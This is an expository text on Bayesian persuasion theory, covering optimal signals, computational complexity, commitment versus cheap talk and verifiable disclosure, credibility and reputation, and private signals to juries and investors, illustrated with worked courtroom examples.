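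With finitely many states, each with positive prior probability, optimal prices always exist. With infinitely many states, the lowest limit still equals the sender's best payoff, but a price function that attains it may not exist. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that one exists if the sender's payoff is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the receiver's belief can change the payoff by at most a proportionate amount. The threshold example has optimal prices even though its payoff jumps at 0.7 and so violates this condition. For smooth payoffs that depend only on the mean, they give a guess-and-verify procedure. The sender guesses which posterior means the best signal induces, draws the tangent to his payoff curve at each, and sets each state's price to the height of the highest tangent there. His guess is right if these prices never fall below his payoff and if each state goes only to means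 whose tangent is highest at that state.

Kolotilin's earlier paper, *Optimal Information Disclosure: A Linear Programming Approach* (2018), used duality to reduce the test for an optimal disclosure rule to simple comparisons. In his model, revealing everything is optimal if and only if the sender would rather reveal any two states than pool them. Revealing nothing is optimal if and only if the sender would rather keep any three states in the uninformative pool than pool two of them and reveal the other. When only the mean matters, Kolotilin also gives exact conditions under which it is optimal to reveal moderate states and hide extreme ones.

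The approach extends to states with several dimensions. In Rayo and Segal's model of prospects, the sender's payoff from a message is the expected profit times the expected relevance. Since xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, his payoff is convex in the expected sum of profit and relevance and concave in their expected difference, so he would like to disclose as much as possible about the sum and as little as possible about the difference. Dworczak and Kolotilin attribute his pooling of profitable prospects with relevant ones to this conflict. Under regularity conditions, the best signal divides the plane of prospects into downward-sloping line segments and reveals only which segment the prospect is on.

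### When the average is not enough

A receiver who fears bad outcomes more than she values good ones doesn't act on the mean of the state alone, and a sender may care about the state as well as the receiver's action. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025) study such cases in *Persuasion and Matching*. They assume that the state and action are both numbers, that the sender always wants a higher action, that the receiver wants a higher action in higher states, and that at every belief the receiver's expected payoff has a single peak over her possible actions.

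Under these assumptions the sender never needs to pool more than two states in one message. The receiver's choice satisfies one equation, which sets her expected marginal payoff to zero. Any pool that satisfies the equation can be broken into pairs and single states that each satisfy it too, so she takes the same action in every state as before. The threshold example illustrates this, although its step payoff doesn't meet their smoothness assumptions. The sender could pair 0.4 with 1, 0.5 with 0.9, and so on, each with equal weight. Every pair averages 0.7, and the receiver still acts 60 percent of the time. Kolotilin and colleagues also give a condition on payoffs under which *every* optimal signal has this form, so wide pools like "above 0.4" are no longer optimal.

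The sender must still decide which states to pair, and whether a pair of extreme states should produce a higher action than a pair of moderate ones. The answer depends on the curvature of both players' payoffs. Kolotilin and colleagues derive conditions for each pattern by asking whether the sender could gain from shifting a little weight between a pair of extreme states and a state between them. In Goldstein and Leitner's model of bank stress tests, a regulator pools the weakest banks it wants funded with the strongest, and those banks receive the most funding. In Guo and Shmaya's model, the sender pools favourable states with states that are unfavourable to a similar degree, and the receiver is more likely to do what the sender wants when the states are moderate. Kolotilin and colleagues find conditions under which the sender should reveal everything, and others under which he should pair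 every state except one in the middle. They apply the same mathematics to gerrymandering, where a party chooses which voters to pool in each district.

### How long the computation takes

A sender whose problem has no special structure can still solve the basic linear program if it is small enough to write down. Suppose the financial adviser has 20 stocks instead of two, and each is independently of low, moderate or high type. A state now specifies the type of every stock, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states, and the program has about 70 billion unknowns. Dughmi and Xu asked when a sender can avoid solving such a large program. They count a problem as easy if the running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of its short description, here the list of stocks and the probabilities of each type.

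If the actions are independent and identically distributed, as the adviser's stocks are, the problem is easy to solve. Because the stocks are all the same in advance, some optimal signal treats them alike. The adviser then only has to choose how likely each type is for the stock he recommends and for the ones he doesn't. He needs to know which of these choices a signal can actually produce, and Dughmi and Xu used auction theory to find out. Recommending a stock is like awarding a single item to one of several bidders, and auction theorists already had a fast test for whether an auction can give bidders a particular set of chances of winning.

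They also found a simpler signal that labels each action without looking at the others. When payoffs are never negative, it earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible payoff. In the two-stock example, a separate analyst could study each stock and label it "buy" if it is moderate, and otherwise with probability 1/4. The client picks a stock labelled "buy" if there is one. At least one stock gets the label with probability 3/4, and a labelled stock is moderate with probability 2/3, so the adviser's expected payoff is 1/2. The best coordinated signal earns 5/9, so labelling the stocks separately reduces the payoff by only a tenth.

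The problem becomes much harder when the actions are independent but not identical, for example if each stock has its own chances of being low, moderate or high. Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's exact best expected payoff is *#P-hard* in this case. The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many routes under a given length visit every city on a list. Counting these routes is at least as hard as determining whether one exists. Computer scientists don't expect polynomial-time algorithms for #P-hard problems. The result surprised Dughmi and Xu because the analogous auction result extends to bidders who differ. They left open whether a sender could draw the right recommendation for each state as it arises without computing the best expected payoff. Their theorem also doesn't rule out approximation. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) gives a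 polynomial-time algorithm that secures a constant fraction of the optimum for independent actions, even when the sender has few messages.

If payoffs can be correlated in any way, the sender may not have a short description of the prior. Dughmi and Xu assume he can only sample states from it. Their algorithm draws many samples, puts the true state at a random position among them, and solves the linear program as if these were the only possible states and all equally likely. It then sends the recommendation that the solution assigns to the true state. Because the true state is also a random draw from the prior, a recommendation that is good enough for the receiver on average over the samples is also good enough under the prior.

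This works if obedience is relaxed slightly, so that the receiver follows any recommendation whose expected payoff is within ε of her best alternative. The sender then gets within ε of the best payoff available under exact obedience, in time polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε, but that time can still be long. With 10 actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the formula behind the guarantee gives a sample size of more than a billion, although fewer samples may be enough in practice.

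Dughmi and Xu show that the sender must give up a little obedience and a little payoff. No algorithm with a bounded number of samples can guarantee exact obedience and come anywhere near the best payoff for every prior, even with two actions and two states. Nor can one guarantee exactly the best payoff while keeping obedience nearly intact. They prove both results by constructing pairs of priors that require different signals but are too similar to tell apart from any fixed number of samples. The guarantee also assumes that the receiver follows the recommendation when another action is only slightly better. Without that assumption, recommendations no longer suffice, and *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* sets up a different linear program.

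## What commitment adds, compared with cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

The calculations so far assume that the sender fixes his signal before he learns the state and then sticks to it. Many real senders do neither. A seller usually knows his product before he describes it, and a firm may withhold a study it dislikes. How much such a sender loses by lacking commitment depends mostly on whether he can lie or can only withhold information.

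### The courtroom under three rules

Suppose first that the prosecutor already knows whether the defendant is guilty and can tell the judge anything, true or false, without penalty. Economists call this *cheap talk*. If some message led the judge to convict, he would send it about every defendant. She would learn nothing from it, so she would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit. So no message can lead to a conviction, even when the defendant is guilty and the prosecutor is telling the truth.

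Now suppose the prosecutor can withhold evidence but cannot fabricate it, which is called *verifiable disclosure*. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor shows the proof and the judge convicts. If the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor says nothing. The judge knows he would have shown proof of guilt if he had it, so she takes his silence to mean the defendant is innocent. She convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and no one else.

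Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed how far this reasoning goes. Suppose sellers have products of quality 1 to 10, in equal numbers, and each can prove his product's quality. If all of them stay silent, buyers pay for the average quality, 5.5, so sellers with quality 6 or more prefer to prove it. The average among the silent then drops to 3, so the sellers at 4 and 5 prove theirs too. This continues until only the worst sellers, who gain nothing by speaking, are still silent. This process, called *unravelling*, requires the audience to be sure that the sender has the evidence. If the prosecutor had no proof in a fifth of all cases, the judge would still acquit when he was silent, and convictions would fall to 24 per 100.

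| Rule | Convictions per 100 | Just verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 70 |
| Verifiable disclosure | 30 | 100 |
| Commitment | 60 | 70 |

Commitment therefore gets the prosecutor 30 more convictions than disclosure does, all of them wrongful. The judge does best under disclosure, where the prosecutor can neither lie nor commit.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) put the three rules into one model in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, and point out that a ban on lying makes no difference to a sender who can fully commit. The prosecutor could promise to stay silent about every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and to prove the innocence of the rest. When he stayed silent, the judge would put the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convict, so she would convict 60 times in 100, as before. Without commitment, he would break this promise, because he would never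 choose to reveal that a defendant is innocent.

A sender can sometimes reach the commitment payoff through verifiable disclosure. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Titova and Zhang for senders whose payoff does not depend on the state. Such a sender can reach the commitment payoff with verifiable evidence if and only if some best signal involves no randomness and he would not gain by revealing the state completely. The threshold example, where the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the receiver acts if its mean is at least 0.7, meets this condition. Whenever the state is above 0.4, the sender can prove it, and the receiver acts. He cannot make this claim when the state is 0.3, and he gains nothing by being more precise when it is 0.9. He gets her to act 60 percent of the time, although there is also an equilibrium in which she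 distrusts vague claims and acts only 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does not meet the condition because his best signal randomizes when the defendant is innocent.

### When cheap talk still carries information

Cheap talk works poorly in the courtroom because the prosecutor wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, which started the cheap talk literature, the sender and receiver partly agree. In the standard example, the state ω is uniform between 0 and 1. The receiver wants her action to equal ω, and the sender wants it to equal ω + b, where the bias b is positive. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the action and their ideal, so the receiver chooses the expected value of ω given what she has heard.

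Suppose the sender has two messages, "low" for states below a cutoff t and "high" for states above it. The receiver responds with t/2 and (1 + t)/2. At the cutoff itself the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, so his ideal action t + b must lie halfway between her two responses:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b

The cutoff is positive only if b is below 1/4. With a larger bias, even a sender who observes a state of 0 would rather say "high", so talk conveys nothing. With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the sender and receiver can do no better than a single division into low and high.

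A sender who can commit reveals everything, however large b is. Because the receiver's errors average zero under any signal, his expected loss is her average squared error plus b². He can't change b², so he does best by eliminating her error. When b is 0.3, moving from cheap talk to commitment cuts each side's expected loss by 1/12. The sender has no wish to mislead the receiver before he learns the state, but he is tempted to once he learns it. Commitment keeps him from acting on that temptation, which benefits both of them.

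In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study senders who, like the prosecutor, care only about the receiver's action. Such a sender will use a message only if no other message gets him more, so every message he uses must give him the same payoff. With more than two actions, his messages can still be informative.

In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. The think tank's payoffs are 1, 2 and 0 respectively. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if she thinks the chance that it is good is at least 3/4. If the think tank says nothing, she keeps the status quo. If she believed the think tank's claim about which reform is good, it would always name reform 2.

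In equilibrium, the think tank always recommends reform 2 when reform 2 is good. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 with probability 2/3 and reform 2 otherwise. A recommendation of reform 1 therefore proves that reform 1 is good. After a recommendation of reform 2, the lawmaker believes that reform 2 is good with probability 3/4, which makes her indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo. She passes it half the time. Both recommendations give the think tank an expected payoff of 1, so it has no reason to deviate.

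A think tank that could commit would make the same recommendations. The lawmaker would then pass reform 2 whenever it was recommended, because the think tank's honesty would no longer depend on her sometimes rejecting it. Commitment would raise the think tank's expected payoff by 2/3, to 5/3, without changing what the lawmaker learns.

On a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, commitment lets the sender join any two points with a straight line. Cheap talk lets him join only points of equal height. His highest payoff from cheap talk is then given by the *quasiconcave envelope*, the smallest function on or above the payoff curve that never falls and then rises. The think tank's curve falls from 1 to 0 and then rises to 2, so the envelope fills the dip up to a height of 1. The prosecutor's curve is a single upward step with no dip, so he gains nothing from cheap talk.

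This means we can find the sender's best cheap-talk payoff by looking for the signal whose worst message is as good for him as possible. If that worst payoff beats saying nothing, some equilibrium delivers it, because he can add noise to the more favourable messages until they are worth no more than the worst one. Lipnowski and Ravid also proved that with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, either cheap talk already gets the sender his favourite outcome or he would strictly gain from commitment.

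### When the sender only sometimes keeps his word

Commitment can also be partial. Suppose the prosecutor announces an investigation, and with probability c the judge sees its true result. Otherwise the prosecutor learns the truth and reports whatever suits him. The judge cannot tell whether the report came from the investigation or from the prosecutor.

If the report "guilty" leads to a conviction, the prosecutor sends it whenever he is free to choose. Let the announced investigation always report "guilty" for the guilty and do so with probability f for the innocent. Among 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and reported as guilty, and 70 × (cf + 1 − c) are innocent and reported as guilty. The judge convicts only if the second number is no more than 30, so

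f ≤ 1 − 4/(7c)

This is possible only if c is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that point the prosecutor still gets 60 convictions in 100, because he makes the announced investigation more accurate to offset the false reports he will send when he is free to choose. With full commitment f is 3/7, at c = 0.8 it is 2/7, and at c = 4/7 it is zero. Below 4/7 even a perfect investigation can't make up for the false reports, and convictions drop from 60 to 0. Using more messages doesn't help, because the prosecutor will send one that leads to conviction for every innocent defendant when he is free to choose, and those cases alone include more than 30 innocent defendants in every 100.

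Fréchette and colleagues also worked out the case where the prosecutor can withhold evidence but not invent it. He wants silence to lead to conviction, so he promises to stay silent about the guilty and to reveal most of the innocent. When he is free to choose, he never reveals innocence, and they assume he proves guilt, since doing so loses him no convictions. He is then silent about 30c guilty defendants and at least 70(1 − c) innocent ones, so silence can lead to conviction only if c is at least 0.7. Above that level he gets 30(1 + c) convictions.

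| Chance that he keeps his word | Convictions per 100 if he can lie | Convictions per 100 if he can only withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 54 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |

Fréchette and colleagues took these opposite effects of commitment into the laboratory, where they varied c directly.

When the prosecutor can lie, the judge gains nothing from his weaker commitment, because she is right 70 percent of the time at every value of c. Other receivers do gain from weaker commitment. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a head of state who wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 0 if it believes the chance of a good economy is below 1/4, 1 once that chance reaches 1/4, and 2 once it reaches 3/4. With a fully independent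 bank, the head of state's best report is equally likely to leave the firm believing the chance is 1/4 or 3/4. The firm then invests 3/2 on average, and its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

If the leader can override the bank a third of the time, the firm no longer trusts that report's good news enough to invest 2, so she commissions a fully revealing report instead. Good news then reaches the firm two times in three and leaves its belief at exactly 3/4. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's profit rises to 1/3. If the bank becomes any less independent, no report can get the firm to invest 2, and the leader does best by saying nothing, which gets an investment of 1.

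Lipnowski and colleagues proved that such a collapse happens at some prior and some level of independence whenever the sender can benefit from persuasion. It almost never happens near full commitment, which supports using the standard model as an approximation there. Their results cover senders who care only about the action, and they credit Min (2021) with the extension to other senders. Min showed that the sender is never worse off when he is more likely to keep his word. In Crawford and Sobel's uniform example, even a small chance that he keeps it makes both sides strictly better off than no chance.

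Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) later asked, in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, whether commitment guarantees the sender his payoff if the receiver need not break ties in his favour. In their example, the judge can convict with either a life sentence or a death sentence and is indifferent between the two. The prosecutor's payoff is 1 for a life sentence, −1 for a death sentence and 0 for an acquittal. With a prior probability of guilt of 0.25, the usual signal earns him 0.5 if she chooses life imprisonment and −0.5 if she chooses death, so if he expects death he does best to investigate nothing. When there is only one way to convict, he can break the judge's tie by making the evidence slightly stronger, but no evidence will make this judge prefer one sentence to the other. Such cases are exceptional. With finitely many states and actions, the sender is sure of his payoff if each action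 that is ever optimal for the receiver is also her only optimal action at some belief. His payoff is then also robust to a small doubt about his commitment.

### When the receiver can check only the frequencies

A buyer of used cars may never see how a dealer grades each car, but she may know that he passes 60 percent of them. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a sender who can secretly change which cases get which message, provided that each message appears as often as he announced. They call a signal *credible* if no such change would benefit him.

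The main example in Lin and Liu's "Credible Persuasion" uses the same numbers as Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. Thirty percent of a dealer's cars are good, and a buyer purchases if the chance that a car is good is at least one half. The dealer gets 2 for any car he sells. An unsold car is worth 1 to him if it is good and nothing if it is bad. His best signal under commitment passes every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones, which earns him 1.2 per car. But he could secretly fail all the good cars and pass bad ones instead. Buyers would still buy, because he would still pass 60 percent of the cars, and he would earn 1.5 per car because he keeps the good ones. Buyers anticipate this, so no grading scheme can sell any cars.

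A school that grades its students for employers can face the same probabilities as the dealer and still be believed. Suppose its payoff is 2 for placing an able student, 1 for placing a weak one and 0 for a student who is not hired. Passing a weak student in place of an able one would lower its payoff by 1, so it keeps to its announced policy. Unlike the dealer, who gains least from selling the cars buyers most want, the school gains most from placing the students employers most want.

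In general, a signal is credible exactly when no chain of swaps among the cases would raise the sender's total payoff. If (θ₁, a₁), …, (θₙ, aₙ) are pairs of a state and an action that both occur, the condition is

Σ u(θᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Σ u(θᵢ, aᵢ₊₁), with aₙ₊₁ = a₁

where u is the sender's payoff. A sender who cares only about the action gets the same total however he matches actions to states, so every signal is credible for him. The prosecutor's 60 convictions therefore survive. He is only indifferent to swapping, however, and seems an unreliable partner on that basis. If he prefers even slightly to convict the guilty, a swap strictly hurts him.

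Caring about the right outcome can also undermine credibility. Suppose a drug firm's best trial leads to full approval for some unsafe drugs and restricted approval for some safe ones. If the firm slightly prefers its fully approved drugs to be the safe ones, it will secretly swap the two groups, and a regulator who expects this will reject every drug in the restricted group. Lin and Liu show that at least one of the sender's best signals is always credible when the receiver has just two actions and both sides gain more from the higher action in higher states. This is not guaranteed with three or more actions.

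Frequencies mean something only if the sender handles many cases. A buyer with access to a single grade has no distribution to check.

### A record of past accuracy

A sender who expects to speak again may stay honest to protect his record. Suppose the prosecutor argues a series of cases before different judges using only cheap talk, and every judge can see what he said in the past and what turned out to be true. If he is caught lying once, no judge listens to him again. Lying about an innocent defendant wins him one conviction now but loses him an average of 0.3 convictions in every later case. If he values each case at a fraction δ of the one before, he does at least as well by staying honest when 0.3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, so δ must be about 0.77 or more.

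An honest prosecutor gets only 30 convictions in 100 cases. To get 60, he would have to lie about 3/7 of the innocent defendants, and the judges would have to accept it. But he will sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth about innocent defendants only if he is indifferent between the two, so each lie must lose him as much later as it wins him today. The lies therefore gain him nothing on average, and he can't do better than 30. Even if the judges know his full record, he does no better than he would with verifiable disclosure.

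Best and Quigley find in *Persuasion for the long run* that when all feedback is public, persuasion often requires punishments that are actually carried out and reduce the sender's payoff, even if everyone can check accuracy perfectly. If the record shows only coarse summary statistics, as online ratings commonly do, the sender can reach the full persuasion payoff without these punishments. In the courtroom, judges might see only whether at least half of the prosecutor's "guilty" reports over a long period were right. This less detailed record would help the prosecutor and hurt the judges, because no single lie would stand out. A prosecutor who wanted as many convictions as the record allowed would report roughly 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty.

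Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti model reputation differently. In their model, the receivers think the sender may be a type who always follows a fixed rule, and a strategic sender can gain by imitating that type. According to Arieli and Stewart, the sender in both lines of work gets the commitment payoff, at least approximately, under some conditions. One of these is hard to meet in a courtroom, because somebody has to find out later whether the defendant was guilty.

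### Secret tests and selective reporting

Arieli and Stewart divide the commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows which investigation the sender ran, she sees all of its results, and he can't forge them. Arieli and Stewart drop the first two parts and keep the third. The sender runs experiments privately and shows the receiver whichever results he likes, and she never learns how many he ran.

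Suppose the prosecutor can always run two tests. He designs them so that a guilty defendant always tests "guilty" and an innocent one does so with probability f, and he shows the judge a "guilty" result if he gets one. An innocent defendant then produces at least one "guilty" result with probability 1 − (1 − f)². To bring this to 3/7, the prosecutor sets f at about 0.24. Taken at face value, a single "guilty" result would put the chance of guilt at 0.64. The judge knows the prosecutor chose which of the two results to show, so he revises it down to 0.5, which is just enough to convict. With ten tests, f would be about 0.05. In each case the judge convicts 60 in 100 defendants, as with full commitment. The extra tests don't raise the conviction rate because the prosecutor has to make each one stricter.

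Arieli and Stewart prove that this works in general under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have a *punishing action* to take when he shows her something unexpected. This action must be optimal for her at some belief, and in every state the sender must like it no better than any action his best signal induces. If the sender cares only about the action, a punishing action always exists, because the induced action he likes least qualifies.

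The first condition matters in the courtroom. If there is a 5 percent chance that the prosecutor can't run any test, silence has to lead to acquittal, or he would always stay silent. Some guilty defendants then go free, and convictions fall to at most 57 per 100. Arieli and Stewart show that the sender keeps his full payoff only if, in every state, his best signal leads to his least favoured action with at least the probability that he has no experiment. The prosecutor's best signal never acquits the guilty, so any chance of having no test lowers his payoff.

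The punishment can also require the receiver to hold odd beliefs. In the drug problem, the firm's best trial leads to restricted approval at a posterior of 0.5. To deter the firm from then secretly running a second test that proves the drug safe, the regulator would have to grant no more than restricted approval even after seeing that proof. She can't make that threat if she must believe the proof. Arieli and Stewart therefore offer a stricter condition, which requires a suitable punishment for every set of states that the evidence leaves open. This condition holds in the courtroom example but not in the drug problem.

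In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), Dai, Fudenberg and Pei reach a more pessimistic result for cases like the drug trial. Their sender publicly commits to a first experiment but may secretly run more, and the receiver doesn't know how many. They study *monotone* problems like the drug trial, where the firm always wants a more favourable decision and the regulator grants one when the drug looks safer. In these problems, the sender is sure of his commitment payoff, however likely he is to be able to run more experiments, only if every belief his best signal induces is credible in a sense the paper defines. In the drug trial, a belief isn't credible if it gives some weight to a state the firm would gain by proving. The posterior of 0.5 that leads to restricted approval fails this test.

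If the regulator is sure the firm can run a secret test, she can't keep granting restricted approval when the firm shows her nothing more. The firm would test again, reveal proof of safety if it found any and keep quiet otherwise, so silence would mean the drug was unsafe. The firm's best remaining plan is a trial that ends in either full approval or rejection. Its payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.75, and the regulator's rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

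### How well the assumption stands up

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend commitment mainly by listing settings that seem to enforce it, beginning with the law. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the United States Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will show the evidence against the accused anyway, so he should end up reporting everything he finds while remaining free to choose where to look, as the model requires. But he must also report evidence he never looked for, and Kamenica and Gentzkow concede in a footnote that an unexpected witness would break the assumption that he controls all the information. The results on secret tests suggest that the duty to disclose matters less than the ban on forgery. The prosecutor keeps his 60 convictions when he can hide tests, but loses all of them if he can fabricate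 reports more than 3/7 of the time.

Registered drug trials are a stronger case. Medical journals and the United States drug regulator require researchers to register a trial's design before it begins, and a departure from the design makes the study invalid. This prevents the firm from secretly running a second test, which would otherwise undermine the drug example. Registration can also help the firm and hurt the regulator, since it restores the arrangement that gave her only 0.2. This assumes that the regulator sees through selective reporting. One who took every favourable study at face value would have much more to gain from a registry.

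Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention schools that choose a coarse grading policy and agencies that choose a scoring procedure for hospitals. These senders know the facts and could secretly break their own rules, so Lin and Liu's condition applies. The school is more likely to meet it, because it wants its best students to get the jobs. A rating agency that earned more from weak clients would be in the used-car dealer's position, and publishing its distribution of ratings wouldn't make it trustworthy. Performance reviews and tenure rules, which Kamenica and Gentzkow say rest on contracts or reputation, depend on somebody noticing when an organisation breaks them. Public taste tests and free software trials don't require the receiver to trust the sender, because the receiver sees both the test and its result.

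Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the commitment assumption can be weakened. If the receiver knows which signal the sender chose, the sender can be free to conceal the result, though not to falsify it, and the possible outcomes stay the same. This is because of unravelling. The judge knows that the prosecutor ran a test that could come back "guilty", so she treats his silence as "innocent". The same reasoning applies to a tobacco company that can conceal the result of a study, provided the public knows it commissioned the study. That condition is restrictive, since a company that wants to conceal a result can often also conceal that it ordered the study.

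A last defence of the model is that it is useful even where no one can commit, because it gives an upper bound on the sender's payoff. In any communication game, the receiver's posteriors average to the prior and she responds to them optimally, so a sender with commitment could produce the same result with a signal and can't do worse than he would without commitment. The bound is sometimes far above what the sender would actually get. It is 5/3 for a think tank that gets 1 from cheap talk, and 60 convictions for a prosecutor who gets none from cheap talk. It also limits only the sender's gain, not how much the receiver learns. In the courtroom example, she learns most under verifiable disclosure, where the prosecutor gets half as many convictions as with commitment.

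## Several receivers: public and private signals

The judge in the courtroom example decides alone, but a jury, a committee or a group of investors contains several receivers. The sender can use a *public signal*, which produces one message that everyone sees, or a *private signal*, which gives each receiver her own message. The sender can correlate the private messages. Arieli and Babichenko's *Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2019) introduced the simplest model for comparing the two kinds of signal. In it, each receiver either acts or doesn't, and her payoff depends only on the state and her own choice. The sender's payoff depends on which receivers act.

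Receivers who share a prior also share a posterior after a public signal. The sender's payoff is again a function of a single belief, and its concave closure gives his best payoff. Private signals can leave the receivers with different beliefs, and the sender chooses how those beliefs vary together.

Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, write both problems as linear programs that differ only in their obedience conditions. Let uᵢ(ω) be receiver i's gain from acting in state ω, and xᵢ(ω) the probability that the sender tells her to act in that state. With private signals, she follows the advice to act if

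Σ μ₀(ω) xᵢ(ω) uᵢ(ω) ≥ 0

What the others hear doesn't enter. A public message names the whole set S of receivers who should act, so the condition becomes

Σ μ₀(ω) π(S | ω) uᵢ(ω) ≥ 0 for every set S that includes her

Adding up the public conditions over all these sets gives the private condition. Any public signal that works therefore also works as a private signal, so in this model being able to signal privately can't make the sender worse off.

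A sender often gains by sending receivers private signals instead of a public one. Suppose a project is good with probability 0.3, and a founder wants as many of two investors as possible to invest. The bold investor invests if the chance that the project is good is at least 0.5, and the cautious one if it is at least 0.75. With private signals, the founder recommends the project to both investors when it is good. When it is bad, he recommends it to the bold investor with probability 3/7 and to the cautious one with probability 1/7. The bold investor then invests 60 percent of the time and the cautious one 40 percent, for an average of one investor. With a public signal, any message that convinces the cautious investor also gives the bold one stronger evidence than she needs. The founder's best public signal convinces both investors 40 percent of the time and neither otherwise, for an average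 of 0.8 investors.

### Three jurors

Suppose three jurors replace the judge and two votes are enough to convict. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and each juror votes to convict if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. For now, each juror cares only about whether her own vote is right.

With a public signal the jurors always vote alike, so the prosecutor gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants, as he did from the judge. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, use the same numbers for a committee that votes on banning cars on certain days, and they show that private messages can do worse than a public signal. If each juror gets an independent report with the error rates of the prosecutor's original investigation, at least two reports are "guilty" for only 39 percent of innocent defendants, down from 43 percent with the public signal, and convictions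 fall to about 58 per 100 defendants.

The prosecutor does much better if he correlates the messages. He tells all three jurors "guilty" about every guilty defendant. For 45 of the 70 innocent ones, he picks two jurors at random, tells them "guilty" and tells the third "innocent". For the other 25, he tells everyone "innocent". Each juror hears "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and, on average, 30 of the 45 innocent ones. When she hears "guilty", her posterior is therefore 0.5 and she votes to convict, so the jury convicts 75 defendants.

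No private signal can produce more than 75 convictions. Each juror, like the judge, will vote to convict at most 30 innocent defendants, so the three together cast at most 90 such votes. Each wrongful conviction takes two of these votes, so there can be at most 45, and the 30 guilty defendants bring the total to 75. Independent messages produce fewer convictions because they sometimes convince only one juror, which is too few to convict, and sometimes all three, which is one more than needed.

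With n jurors and k required votes, the same count gives the prosecutor up to 30n/k wrongful convictions, or all 70 if that is fewer. He could convict everyone if one vote of three were enough. If the jury had to be unanimous, private messages would get him no more convictions than a public signal.

Each juror's vote is still right 70 percent of the time, as it would be with no investigation, but the jury's verdict is right only 55 percent of the time because the prosecutor has arranged for jurors to make mistakes two at a time.

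### Matching the correlation to the sender's aim

With two states, the sender can first set each receiver's chance of being wrongly told to act as high as obedience allows, then choose how to correlate the receivers' signals. The best correlation depends on the sender's objective. Dughmi and Xu report that Arieli and Babichenko worked out the best private signal for three kinds of objective.

In the *supermodular* case, each additional receiver is worth more to the sender the more receivers he has already persuaded, as with a project that needs broad support. He should then make his false recommendations to different receivers in the same cases. If some receivers are easier to persuade than others, he convinces only the most easily persuaded in some cases, the two most easily persuaded in others, and so on. If the receivers are identical, they all hear the same thing, so a public signal does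 just as well.

The opposite case is *submodular*, where each additional receiver who acts is worth less to the sender. If the sender also cares only about how many receivers act, he should keep that number as steady as he can. In the jury example, he can convince an average of 9/7 jurors when the defendant is innocent, so he convinces one juror with probability 5/7 and two with probability 2/7. A sender who needs a fixed number of votes, as the prosecutor does, instead convinces exactly that many jurors or none. If the sender's payoff is proportional to the number of receivers who act, he doesn't care how their signals are correlated.

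A sender can do much better with private signals than with public ones. In an example from Dughmi and Xu, the sender needs just one of n identical receivers to act. Suppose there are nine investors and a project that is good with probability 0.1. The sender tells all nine to invest when the project is good, and tells one, chosen at random, when it is bad. An investor who hears "invest" then believes the project is good with probability one half, which is just enough to make them invest, so someone always does. The best public signal gets an investment only 20 percent of the time. With n investors and a prior of 1/(n+1), the private scheme still always gets an investment, while the success rate of the best public signal falls towards zero as n grows.

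### When jurors ask whether their vote matters

Jurors probably care about the verdict as well as their own votes. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other two disagree, and the prosecutor's private scheme can fail if a juror takes this into account. If the defendant is guilty, all three jurors vote to convict, so no single vote is decisive. If the defendant is innocent and a juror has heard "guilty", exactly one other juror has heard it too, so her vote is decisive. She should therefore acquit, even though she thinks the chance of guilt is one half, because her vote matters only when the defendant is innocent. Kerman and colleagues call this an instance of the *swing voter's curse*, an idea from Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996).

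The public signal still works under this reasoning because the jurors always vote alike and no vote is ever decisive. This is weak support, because for the same reason it is also an equilibrium for all three jurors to convict everyone regardless of the evidence. Kerman and colleagues exclude such equilibria by requiring that each voter do best by voting on her own belief when the others do the same. They find that, unless the vote must be unanimous, the sender's best signal under this requirement never makes any voter decisive.

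In the courtroom, the prosecutor therefore needs one more vote than the rule requires whenever he gets a conviction. With three jurors and two required votes, he must convince all three, which brings him back to 60 convictions. With five jurors and three required votes, he convinces four at a time and gets 67.5 convictions, compared with 80 if the jurors don't vote strategically. With 101 jurors and a simple majority, he gets about 88 convictions with strategic voting and about 89 without it, so the difference is small in a large group.

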